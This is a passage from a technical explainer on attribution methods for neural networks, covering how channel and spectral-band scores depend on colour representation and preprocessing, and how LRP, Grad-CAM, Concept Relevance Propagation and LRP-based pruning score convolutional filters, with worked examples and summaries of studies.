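They then checked whether the top bands matched those expected from physics. Burned ground reflects more red and short-wave infrared light, so they expected three of the six bands to rank highly. SSI's top three included 60% of the expected bands on average, compared with 42% for Integrated Gradients. A random order would average 50%, so SSI did only moderately better than chance and Integrated Gradients did worse than chance.

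That comparison may penalise a method for describing the network accurately. Ma and colleagues left near-infrared off the list because burned ground reflects less of it. But when the baseline is the mean, an unusually low value can count in favour of a class, as green does at pixel 2 of the example network, so a method could be correct to rank near-infrared first.

The tests did not include LRP, so it is unclear whether SSI's band rankings are better than LRP totals. SSI is slower because it needs up to 8,960 runs of the network for one EuroSAT image, while LRP produces a relevance score for every band at every pixel in a single backward pass.

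## Scores for colours and spectral bands

Gradient × input attributes 6 points of the example network's score to red and 1 point to green. These numbers depend on our choice to describe each pixel by its red and green values. We could describe the same pixel in other ways, such as by separating brightness from colour, as video formats usually do.

### Brightness and difference

Suppose we describe each pixel by these two values:

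brightness = red + green
difference = red − green

Replacing red and green with brightness (red + green) and difference (red − green) turns the pixels (1, 2) and (3, 1) into (3, −1) and (4, 2). This loses no information, because red = (brightness + difference)/2 and green = (brightness − difference)/2. A network that first converts the new values back to red and green gives every image the same score as before.

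The new gradients follow from the chain rule. Raising brightness slightly while the difference stays fixed raises red and green by half that amount each. Raising the difference while brightness stays fixed raises red by half the amount and lowers green by half. So

∂S/∂brightness = ½ × (∂S/∂red + ∂S/∂green)
∂S/∂difference = ½ × (∂S/∂red − ∂S/∂green)

The gradients for red and green are (0, 1) at pixel 1 and (2, −1) at pixel 2. The new gradients are therefore (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and multiplying them by the new values gives:

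| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3.5 |
| Difference | −1 × −0.5 = 0.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3.5 |
| Pixel total | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Brightness and difference get 3.5 points each, whereas red and green get 6 and 1. Integrated Gradients from black gives the same result, because the straight path from black passes through the same images whether they are described by red and green or by brightness and difference.

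The pixel totals are still 2 and 5. They stay the same under any reversible linear description of colour, because the change in the gradients cancels the change in the values. A heatmap that adds gradient × input over the channels therefore doesn't depend on which of these descriptions we use. The channel scores do depend on it, as does the saliency map, which changes from (1, 2) to (0.5, 1.5).

A channel's score can change even when its values stay the same. If we describe each pixel by red and the difference between red and green, red scores 4 instead of 6. The gradient for red measures how the output changes when red changes and the other value stays fixed. If the difference stays fixed, green has to rise along with red. The importance of red therefore depends on what we hold fixed while red changes.

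With some descriptions of a colour, the points also no longer add up to the score. Suppose we use brightness and red's share of it, which is red / (red + green). Doubling the brightness at a fixed share doubles the score, so gradient × input gives brightness all 7 points. It gives the share another 8, making the total 15 instead of 7.

| Description of each pixel | First value | Second value | Total |
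|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Brightness, difference | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Red, difference | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Brightness, red's share | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline restores the last row's total to 7, with 5.67 for brightness and 1.33 for the share. Common hue-based colour systems are non-linear in the same way.

### The importance of orange

We can't determine how important orange is from a channel score. Orange combines a lot of red with less green and little blue, so the relevance of an orange object is spread over several channels. The red channel's score also includes the relevance of the red light from white, yellow and pink objects.

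Adding a hue channel doesn't solve this, because its score covers every hue. Hue is also an angle, and the usual scale starts and ends at red. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the hue value, so the hue of a pure red pixel at 0° gets no relevance, while the gradient for an almost identical red at 359° is multiplied by nearly the largest possible value.

One solution is to group the pixels by hue and add up the relevance in each group. In the example image, we can call pixel 2 orange because it has more red than green, which gives the orange group 5 of the 7 points. However, this score is the relevance of the pixels that are orange, and that relevance may not come from their colour. A network might recognise a basketball by its black lines, and the orange pixels next to those lines would still get relevance.

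We can separate the effect of the colour from that of the object by editing the image. If we replace pixel 2 with a grey of the same brightness (equal amounts of red and green), it becomes (2, 2) and the score falls from 7 to 4. If we make the pixel black instead, the score falls to 2. The orange pixel therefore contributes 5 points, of which 3 depend on its being orange and 2 would remain for an equally bright grey.

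### An astronomer's colour

An astronomer's colour uses a logarithmic scale, on which the chain rule gives

∂S/∂(log red) = red × ∂S/∂red

with natural logarithms. The right-hand side is red's gradient × input, so 6 and 1 are also the slopes of the score with respect to the logarithms of red and green. Increasing red by 1% at both pixels raises the score by 0.06, and increasing green by 1% raises it by 0.01.

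The image becomes redder, in the astronomer's sense, when the ratio of red to green rises. We can raise that ratio by about 1% in several ways:

| Change at both pixels | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Red up 1%, green fixed | +0.06 |
| Red up 0.5%, green down 0.5% | +0.025 |
| Red fixed, green down 1% | −0.01 |

All three produce the same change in colour, but the score rises in two cases and falls in the other. The size and even the sign of a network's sensitivity to g − r therefore depend on which brightness we hold fixed.

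Multiplying a magnitude by its gradient is also a poor measure of contribution, because the result depends on the zero point of the magnitude scale, which is a convention. A black baseline can't be used either, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A typical galaxy would be a more sensible baseline, or we could change the ratio of the bands directly and rerun the network.

### Which value counts as zero

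Gradient × input always assigns zero relevance to an input value of zero. Subtracting each channel's mean shifts zero from black to the average colour, so black pixels can then receive relevance but pixels of the average colour can't.

Channel scores also have the input-shift problem described earlier. The table uses the same image each time, with the first layer adjusted to keep the score at 7. A *z-score* is a value minus its channel's mean, divided by the channel's standard deviation.

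| Preprocessing | Red value that becomes 0 | Red's score | Green's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Each channel rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| z-score | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| z-score plus 10 | −8 | 22 | 1 |

Rescaling a channel doesn't affect its gradient × input, so only the choice of zero matters here. Green's gradients at the two pixels are 1 and −1, so moving its zero point raises one pixel's contribution and lowers the other's by the same amount, leaving green's score at 1.

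The same issue arises in storm detection. *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers* (Radke, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) applies LRP-0 to networks that label every point on a global weather grid as part of a tropical cyclone, an atmospheric river (a long, narrow stream of moist air) or neither. The main network's four input channels are water vapour in the air column, two wind components and sea-level air pressure. Experts created the training labels by marking the storms in simulated weather.

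Water vapour was the most relevant variable, and pressure was "rather irrelevant". The maps also looked physically sensible. The relevant patterns included small peaks of water vapour and circular winds for cyclones, and long bands of moisture and eastward winds for atmospheric rivers.

The networks took z-scores as input, so an average value of any variable got zero relevance even if it helped to identify a storm. Radke and colleagues therefore also trained networks on values rescaled to between 0 and 1, and on z-scores plus 10. Adding 10 keeps almost every value away from zero, but it also means that gradient × input compares the weather with a state ten standard deviations below average in every variable, which is unlike any real atmosphere.

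The low score for pressure is surprising, because conventional programs often use pressure minima to find cyclones. A likely explanation is that wind and pressure are closely linked in a storm and the network took the information from the wind. In that case the score describes this network correctly but doesn't show that pressure is uninformative. The choice of zero is probably not the reason for the low score, since the pressure in a cyclone is well below average.

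### Watermarks and bright photographs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions follow what a network has learned or just highlight whatever stands out. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a pale, translucent watermark to some of them. They then trained convolutional networks on three versions of the data:

- In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue.
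- In the *balanced* version, half of each had it, so it said nothing about the class.
- In the third version, no image had it.

The confounded networks used the clue. They scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both. These scores are the probability that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

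The researchers then ran every network on the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and computed the *relative importance of the watermark*:

RIW = average |attribution| per pixel in the watermark / average |attribution| per pixel in the whole image

An RIW of 1 means that the watermarked pixels got no more importance than the average pixel. The averages are for cat photographs with the watermark. Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients.

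| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area had an RIW between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge detector gave 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it.

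Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the network was confounded or balanced, meaning whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training, explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends far more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how useful it is for the task.

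The result supports a narrower conclusion about the methods themselves, because attribution is supposed to measure what affected the score, and a watermark can affect the score without being useful. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on photographs that had them, falling from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced test images, so the watermark was probably changing their outputs. The balanced networks may have learned to subtract it, as filter A subtracts green. In both cases, a faithful method should give the watermark some relevance. RIW also ignores signs, so it can't show whether the watermark counted as evidence for a dog.

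The experiment undermines a popular use of these maps, which is to detect shortcuts that a network has learned. In a well-known case from 2019, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and researchers took this as a sign that their network relied on the watermark. This is weak evidence, because the map can look much the same for a network that has not learned that shortcut.

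Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The networks were about as accurate, but the pale watermark now had values close to zero. LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP gave that area less relevance with the watermark than without it, for all three kinds of training. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. So for these methods, much of the watermark's apparent importance came from storing white as 1. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra relevance.

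A second experiment measured the importance of a whole channel. The group converted 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles to hue, lightness and saturation, and computed the *relative importance of lightness*:

RIL = Σ |attribution to lightness| / Σ (average of |attribution| over the three channels)

The sums run over all the pixels. An RIL of 1 means lightness got an average share, and 3 means it got everything. In the example network, which has only two channels, the same ratio for red is 6/4.5 = 1.33 with LRP-0.

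For the confounded networks, the researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. For the balanced networks, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. With every method except deconvolution, lightness got more relevance in bright photographs and less in dark ones, whatever the training. We would expect this from methods that multiply by the input value, because a dark pixel has a lightness near zero. If attribution followed usefulness, the confounded networks should have given lightness more relevance in both dark and bright photographs, since both indicated the class.

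Training still had some effect, as the gap between bright and dark photographs was wider for the confounded networks, especially with LRP-αβ. Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the input, correctly gave lightness slightly more relevance for those networks in both dark and bright photographs. However, its insensitivity to the image in some other networks remains a problem.

### Scaling each image separately

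Some preprocessing depends on the image itself. In *Turning spectra into images improves plant trait retrieval with 2D-CNNs*, Lopatin, Kattenborn and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of 1,721 narrow bands for predicting eight plant traits, such as water and protein content. They folded each spectrum into a square image and rescaled the image so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1.

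They computed Integrated Gradients for the rescaled values rather than the original spectrum. If they had included the rescaling in the calculation, they explain, the gradient would have concentrated on the few bands that set the scale. For example, suppose a spectrum has three bands with values of 1, 2 and 5, and the output is 8 times the rescaled value of the middle band. Rescaling gives 0, 0.25 and 1, so the output is 2.

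| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the original values | −1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | |
| Gradient × input, original values | −1.5 | 4 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, rescaled values | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Bands 1 and 3 matter only because they determine the scale. With 1,721 bands, the brightest one's score would include such effects from all the others. The resulting peak would be arithmetically correct, because changing the brightest band would change the prediction. But the peak would appear for every trait, so we couldn't learn anything about the plant's chemistry from it.

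Lopatin and colleagues compared their band scores with a physical model of how each trait affects reflected light. The correlation was 0.45 for protein and 0.33 for leaf water, but only 0.06 for carotenoids, a group of pigments. The network still predicted carotenoids well, explaining 69% of their variance. Its carotenoid scores were highest near 703 nanometres, where chlorophyll has a strong effect, rather than between 440 and 520, where carotenoids have a weak one. The researchers explain that plants with more chlorophyll tend to have more carotenoids, so the network could estimate carotenoids from chlorophyll.

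Data from new field campaigns supported this explanation. The variance explained fell from 69% to 5% for carotenoids, but only from 70% to 38% for leaf water, whose scores had peaked at a real spectral feature of water. The test used a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result suggests that a peak in band scores at a physically implausible wavelength can be a useful warning.

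The folding also affected the scores. Every 42nd band fell at the right edge of the image, where the gradient dropped to 6% of its normal size. This caused a ripple that made up between 19% and 41% of the variation in the band scores, depending on the trait. The network really was less sensitive to those bands, but only because of where they were in the image.

### Bands of different widths

Dividing the spectrum more finely spreads the same attribution over more bands, so each one gets a lower score. Barbosa, Estrela and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Towards the Habitable Worlds Observatory*, with networks that estimate the gases in a planet's atmosphere from its reflected light. They simulated about 110,000 spectra of Earth-like planets for two proposed space telescopes and applied Integrated Gradients with the average brightness in each detector as the baseline.

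The detectors divide the spectrum into intervals, or bins, and the ultraviolet bins are about eight times as wide as the visible ones. Suppose an ultraviolet bin 0.08 microns wide has an attribution of 4, and a visible bin 0.01 microns wide has an attribution of 1. The ultraviolet bin ranks higher by total attribution, but dividing by width reverses the order, giving 100 per micron for the visible bin and 50 for the ultraviolet one.

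For ozone in an atmosphere like today's, with the LUVOIR-B telescope design, the bin with the largest attribution was in the ultraviolet, at 0.261 microns. However, the visible range from 0.40 to 0.70 microns had 34% of the total attribution, and the ultraviolet below 0.35 microns had only 12%. Barbosa and colleagues consider both measures useful, attribution per bin for identifying which parts of a detector the network needs, and attribution per micron for identifying where in the spectrum observing time is best spent.

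The ultraviolet attributions for ozone nearly always had the same sign across planets, but many of the visible ones changed sign and partly cancelled in the average. A map of average signed attributions therefore made the visible range look less important than it was.

The highest-scoring bins for several gases were close to wavelengths where those gases are known to absorb light, though nobody had given the network these wavelengths. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the network's predictions were good. For methane in a modern atmosphere, the top bin was at 1,659 nanometres, near a known methane feature, yet its predictions explained only about 32% of the variance in methane.

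### Removing, swapping and recolouring

Barbosa and colleagues point out that their attributions don't show how the network would respond if someone added an oxygen feature to a spectrum. Finding that out requires changing the input and running the network again. Here are several such edits to the example image:

| Edit | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Set red to zero | 3 | −4 |
| Set green to zero | 8 | +1 |
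| Turn the image grey, keeping each pixel's brightness | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Swap red and green within each pixel | 6 | −1 |
| Swap the two pixels' red values | 5 | −2 |

Setting red to zero makes the image both darker and less red, so the fall of 4 mixes two effects. Turning the image grey removes only the colour. The resulting fall of 3.5 equals the difference's score under gradient × input, because this network behaves linearly between the image and its grey version.

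Swapping red and green also keeps the brightness, and it tests whether the network's output depends on which colour is which. The total change of −1 understates the effect, because pixel 1 gains one point while pixel 2 loses two. Swapping the red values between the pixels keeps the total amounts of red and green and tests whether the output depends on where the red is.

In their lightness experiment, Clark and colleagues also tested full-size networks on recoloured photographs. The confounded networks scored 0.97 on test photographs with the same link between lightness and class, but only 0.64 when the researchers darkened and lightened both classes equally. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both. The test revealed a dependence on lightness that the attributions had mostly failed to show. But the researchers knew what to change because they had introduced the link themselves. When nobody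 knows what a network relies on, researchers can use an attribution map to find things to test.

Direct tests can also challenge a conclusion drawn from maps. In *Estimating the Triaxiality of Massive Clusters from 2D Observables in MillenniumTNG*, Delgado, Ntampaka and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate the three-dimensional shapes of simulated galaxy clusters. The network received images in three X-ray bands, a fourth image showing how the cluster's hot gas affects the cosmic microwave background, and data on the individual galaxies.

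Delgado and colleagues made a separate saliency map for each of the four images, using absolute gradients scaled to the range 0 to 1. They looked for pixels with a value of at least 0.1 in all four maps. Many clusters had few or no such pixels, so the group concluded that each wavelength contributes different information.

That inference is weak because gradient maps are noisy, and four noisy maps would rarely agree on individual pixels even if the images contained the same information. The maps also showed little response at the bright centres of the clusters. The researchers suggest that the centres look too similar to be informative, but preprocessing may have contributed. Before giving the images to the network, they replaced each pixel value X by tanh(log₁₀(X/mean + 1)), which almost removes a tenfold difference in brightness between very bright pixels. A pixel at 100 times the mean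 becomes 0.96, and one at 1,000 times the mean becomes 0.995.

They also trained 31 versions of the network with different combinations of inputs left out. When they left out a single image or one kind of galaxy data, the share of clusters with accurately estimated shapes stayed within about 15% of the full network's result. Performance fell most when they left out all four images. This suggests that the images contain much of the same information, or that the network didn't need everything in them.

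As with ROAR, retraining shows whether a new network can predict accurately without a band, but not how much the original network used it. An astronomer planning observations needs to know whether the band can be left out. To find out how much the original network used it, the researchers would have to replace the band in that network's input, for example with the same band from another cluster, and measure how much the predictions change.

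## Scores for convolutional filters

LRP gives a relevance to every unit inside a network as well as to every input value, so we can use it to score the convolutional filters in addition to the input channels. With the filter scores, we can see which of the network's learned patterns mattered, and not just which part of the input.

### Stopping at a hidden layer

To score the filters of one layer, we run LRP from the class score down to that layer's feature maps and stop there. Adding up the relevance over each feature map, as we did for each input channel, gives one number per filter:

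R(filter) = Σ over rows and columns of R(filter, row, column)

In the example network, A scores 4 and B scores 3.

Conservation makes it harder to compare filters from different layers. A layer with 64 filters and a layer with 512 filters have the same total relevance, so the average filter in the wider layer has an eighth as much.

We can also start the backward pass at a filter instead of the class score. *Harnessing Spatial Homogeneity of Neuroimaging Data* (Eitel, Weygandt and colleagues, 2020) did this with networks that classify brain scans, to see which parts of a scan a particular filter responded to. In the example network, starting from A's output of 2 at pixel 2 gives 3 to red and −1 to green under LRP-0. These scores show how much each colour contributed to A's output, but they are the same whether that output raises or lowers the class score. Starting from the class score and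 passing through A gives 6 to red and −2 to green instead. For a class whose weight on A is −2, it would give −6 and 2.

### Relevance and removal

Removing filter A by setting its feature map to zero lowers the score by 4, and removing filter B the same way lowers it by 3. These changes equal the filters' relevances because the score is just a weighted sum of the values in the feature maps, so removing one filter's term leaves the other's unchanged.

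This no longer holds if there are more layers above the filters. Suppose the network has another unit, C, which adds ReLU(sum of A's map − sum of B's map) to the score. For our image the sums are 2 and 3, so C outputs 0, and the score and both relevances stay the same. But if we remove B, C outputs 2, and the score falls only from 7 to 6.

| Filter | Relevance | Fall when removed, without C | Fall when removed, with C |
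|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |

LRP does not account for C because C was off when the network classified the image. A deep network has many such units, so it may not need a filter that has high relevance. A filter's relevance also depends on the LRP rules we use in the layers above it.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM also gives one number per filter. It takes the gradient of the class score at every position of a feature map and averages these gradients to get the filter's weight:

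weight of filter k = average over positions of ∂S/∂(feature map k)

The gradient is 2 everywhere on A's feature map and 1 everywhere on B's, so the weights are 2 and 1. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets any negative totals to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ over filters of weight k × feature map k)

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × A's feature map | 0 | 4 |
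| 1 × B's feature map | 2 | 1 |
| Heatmap | 2 | 5 |

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image. Its heatmaps look coarse because the last feature maps of a large network may have only 14 by 14 positions.

The weights measure sensitivity, so they are a poor guide to how much each filter contributed. In an image with more green than red at every pixel, A's feature map would be all zeros, but its weight could still be 2. The weights also depend on scale, as the gradients of input values do. If we halved A's outputs and doubled its weight in the last layer, its relevance would still be 4, but its Grad-CAM weight would double to 4. Multiplying each filter's original Grad-CAM weight by the sum of its feature map gives 4 and 3, the same as LRP.

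Averaging the gradient can also hide a filter completely. Suppose A's gradient were 2 at pixel 1 and −2 at pixel 2. The average would be 0 and A would disappear from the heatmap, although its output at pixel 2 would lower the score by 4 points. This can happen in networks such as VGG-16, where several fully connected layers follow the convolutions, but not in a network that averages each feature map just before a single last layer, because the gradient is then the same at every position.

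The final ReLU removes evidence against the class. If the last layer's weight on A were −2, pixel 2 would total −4 + 1 = −3, and the heatmap would show 0 there.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

An ordinary LRP heatmap adds together the relevance that passed through all the filters, so it may highlight a bird's head without showing whether the network used the colour of the eye or the shape of the beak. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that separates these contributions, *Concept Relevance Propagation* (CRP). The last of its three steps is called Relevance Maximization.

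1. Run LRP down to a chosen layer, add up the relevance of each feature map, and rank the filters.
2. Pick a filter, set the relevance of every other filter in that layer to zero, and continue the backward pass to the pixels. This gives a heatmap of where that filter contributed to the class score.
3. Search a set of images for the ones in which the filter had the highest relevance, and use them to work out what the filter detects.

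The second step adds one factor to the LRP rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ δⱼ × (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here δⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to the chosen filter and 0 otherwise. For the example network, LRP-0 gives these maps:

| | Pixel 1, red | Pixel 1, green | Pixel 2, red | Pixel 2, green | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A only | 0 | 0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Through B only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Through both | 0 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 7 |

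The separate maps reveal the −2 and the 1 that partly cancel in green's relevance at pixel 2.

We can also select several filters at once. Selecting two in the same layer keeps the relevance that passes through either of them, while selecting one in each of two layers keeps only the relevance that passes through both. We can add up each filter's relevance over just one part of the image to find out which filters mattered there.

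Researchers usually find example images for a filter by looking for those that activate it most strongly. In the example network, this selects the same images as relevance, because A's relevance is always twice its activation. In a deeper network, the two methods can select different images, because relevance also depends on how later layers use the filter's output. Relevance is also specific to a class, so a filter can have different example images for different classes.

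Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. But the most relevant pattern was a texture of dots, which the heatmaps for individual filters showed on the bird's body. Another filter, which seemed to detect red spots, also had some relevance in the tail, which has a thin red stripe. The descriptions "dots" and "red spots" are the researchers' interpretations of the example images.

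CRP can also trace where a filter's relevance came from in the layer below. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a filter that seemed to detect animals on branches depended on lower-layer filters for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

### A watermark and a set of buttons

In another experiment, LRP highlighted a watermark across a photograph of a safe, and Achtibat and colleagues looked for the filters responsible. The images that most strongly activated these filters suggested that they detected white strokes. The images in which the filters were most relevant were more specific, and showed that the network used the filters mainly to detect written characters.

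The researchers then set the feature maps of the 20 most relevant filters in that region to zero, one after another. The network became less confident, but these filters were not decisive for recognising the safe. This test gives better evidence than the heatmap alone, but zeroing the filters also removes anything else they detect. Editing the watermark out of the photograph would test its effect more directly.

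One of these filters, number 361, was also relevant for images of whistles, mops, screws, can openers and mosquito nets, many of which had similar watermarks. The network also used this filter legitimately, to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting the filter to remove the shortcut could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas and spider webs.

Filters that respond to the same things can also have opposite effects on a class. Achtibat and colleagues found four filters in VGG-16 that all responded to buttons or keys and would have looked interchangeable from their activations alone. For a photograph of a remote control, the two that preferred round buttons had positive relevance and one that preferred keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, these signs were nearly reversed. The fourth filter had little relevance for either class but was highly relevant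 for typewriter keyboards.

### A user study

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people without a background in AI. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants recruited online saw explanations of the networks' predictions and judged whether the border had influenced those predictions. There were 25 participants for each explanation method.

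| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Participants who saw CRP were significantly more accurate overall than those who saw the other four methods, which also included SHAP and ordinary LRP. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did the worst. Those who saw CRP were almost as confident but rated its explanations the least clear.

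The improvement over ordinary LRP is large enough to take seriously, but participants saw the separate heatmaps and the example images together, so the study can't show which caused it. Participants also knew in advance to look for the border, and finding an unknown shortcut would be harder. Even with CRP, they wrongly blamed the border in about 27% of the cases where it had no effect.

### Does one filter encode one concept?

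CRP is easiest to interpret if each filter detects one concept, such as fur or eyes. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) points out that CRP assumes this because a filter's weights are the same for every image. But fixed weights only guarantee that the filter always does the same calculation, and the result can be high for several different things.

We could describe filter 361 as detecting one concept (thin white lines) or three (letters, whiskers and webs). Its relevance score is the same either way, but the description matters when someone names the filter "watermark" after looking at a few example images and then reads every high score as evidence of a watermark.

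The assumption can also fail when a concept is spread over several filters. Achtibat and colleagues treat each filter as one concept for simplicity, but they acknowledge that sets of filters generally encode concepts. Spreading a concept over several filters can change the ranking. Suppose we replace filter A in the example network with two identical copies, each with a last-layer weight of 1 instead of 2. The network computes the same score for every image, and the concept "more red than green" still contributes 4 points, but each copy has a relevance of only 2, so B ranks first with 3.

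Adding up the relevance of similar filters would fix this example. Achtibat and colleagues measure how similar two filters are by calculating the cosine similarity between their feature maps on the filters' example images. They found the group of button filters this way, but adding up their relevance would have cancelled out the evidence that separates remote controls from laptops.

Even a perfect list of concepts doesn't show how they are arranged. Summing over the feature map discards this information. Finzel and colleagues use CRP to find relevant filters and then learn rules about the positions of the concepts, such as a teapot's spout being to the right of its handle.

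### Pruning as a test

*Pruning* means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. It also provides a practical test of filter scores, because removing the lowest-scoring filters should do little harm. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) ran LRP with the z-plus rule on a set of reference images and added up the relevance for each filter. They started the backward pass from 1 instead of the class score, so that images on which the network was confident would not count for more. They then repeatedly removed the 5% of filters with the lowest relevance and recalculated the scores.

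They compared LRP with three other ways of ranking filters:

- The weight criterion uses the size of the filter's weights and needs no images.
- The gradient criterion uses the size of the gradient.
- The Taylor criterion uses a first-order estimate of how removing the filter would change the network's error.

In the main experiments they trained the network further after each round of removal. These are some of the resulting test accuracies, in per cent:

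| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight | Taylor | Gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.6 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| VGG-16, Event 8 | 55% | 96.0 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| VGG-16, Oxford Flowers | 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 74.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 85.4 |
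| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.2 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 94.2 |

LRP did best or tied for best in each row, and its lead was larger on ResNet-50. But further training can compensate for a bad choice of filters, so this is a lenient test of the scores.

The differences were much larger without further training. Yeom and colleagues picked three ImageNet classes at random, used ten images of each to score the filters, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. On ResNet-50, accuracy with LRP was up to 30 percentage points higher than with the weight criterion, up to 52 higher than with Taylor and up to 55 higher than with the gradient. On VGG-16, the largest leads were 27, 10 and 28 points respectively. These are the widest gaps at any level of pruning, so the typical advantage was smaller.

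Smaller experiments suggest that LRP did well because its selection of units depends less on the choice of reference points. The researchers trained networks with 3,000 hidden units on simple two-dimensional data and repeated the scoring with different reference points. On average, the top 250 units for any two sets of points overlapped by at least 92% with LRP, 64% to 76% with the gradient and 46% to 51% with Taylor. The weight criterion still did best when there was only one reference point per class.

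In the same experiments, removing a third of the units preserved the network's decisions well, whether the units were ranked by LRP or by the weight criterion. Yet the two methods' sets of 250 lowest-ranked units overlapped by at most 10%. Two very different rankings can therefore both pass a pruning test, probably because large networks contain many dispensable units. Passing the test shows that a method can find dispensable filters, but not that its whole ranking is right.

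LRP also did not produce the fastest networks. On Scene 15, the VGG-16 network pruned with LRP had fewer parameters than the one pruned with Taylor (49.7 million versus 53.1 million), but needed more multiply-and-add operations per image (6.9 billion versus 4.7 billion). LRP removed more filters from the upper layers, while Taylor removed more from the lower ones, where feature maps are larger and each filter takes more computation. Conservation may partly explain this, because each layer has the same total relevance, which is divided among more filters in VGG-16's upper layers.

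### When a fixed removal rate fails

Removing 5% of the filters at a time can make a network's accuracy collapse. In *An accuracy-aware extension to lrp-based pruning for CNNs* (2026, first released in 2025), Yasui, Matsuki and Sato studied networks that had to keep recognising two ImageNet classes, with 30 reference images for each and no further training. Once the network got worse at one class, its accuracy on that class soon collapsed, and it eventually assigned every image to the other class.

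Their explanation is that a class the network recognises poorly has a weak output and so sends less relevance back to its filters. These filters fall in the ranking, the next round removes some of them, and the network recognises the class even less well. The strength of this effect should depend on how the backward pass starts. Yeom and colleagues gave every image the same starting relevance, which should limit the effect.

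The remedy is to check the accuracy after every removal. Yasui and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the class accuracies:

A = number of classes / Σ over classes of (1 / accuracy of the class)

The harmonic mean falls sharply if accuracy on any one class is low. Accuracies of 90% and 90% give 0.90, while 100% and 80% give 0.89, and 100% and 0% give 0. If A falls after a removal, the method undoes it and tries removing half as many filters. If removing a single filter lowers A, the method tries up to ten of the lowest-ranked filters in turn and keeps the removal that leaves A highest.

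This table shows the average accuracy over all levels of pruning up to 95%, where 1 is perfect:

| Network | LRP with accuracy checks | LRP, recalculated every 5% | LRP, calculated once | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.864 | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.429 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.850 | 0.751 | 0.759 | 0.439 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.870 | 0.796 | 0.808 | 0.362 |

Recalculating the relevance after each round, as Yeom and colleagues did, worked better on VGG-16 than calculating it once, but slightly worse on the two ResNets. The checks also protected the weaker class. In one run on VGG-16, they raised the average accuracy of whichever class was doing worse from 0.493 to 0.792.

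The results support LRP as a way to rank filters, since it did far better than the weight criterion even without the checks. But the checks matter more than the ranking. When Yasui and colleagues added them to the weight criterion on VGG-16, its result rose from 0.429 to 0.812, close to the 0.864 for LRP. Measuring the effect of each removal made up for most of the weakness of a crude score. It takes longer, but a network needs pruning only once.

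### Groups of filters in an EEG network

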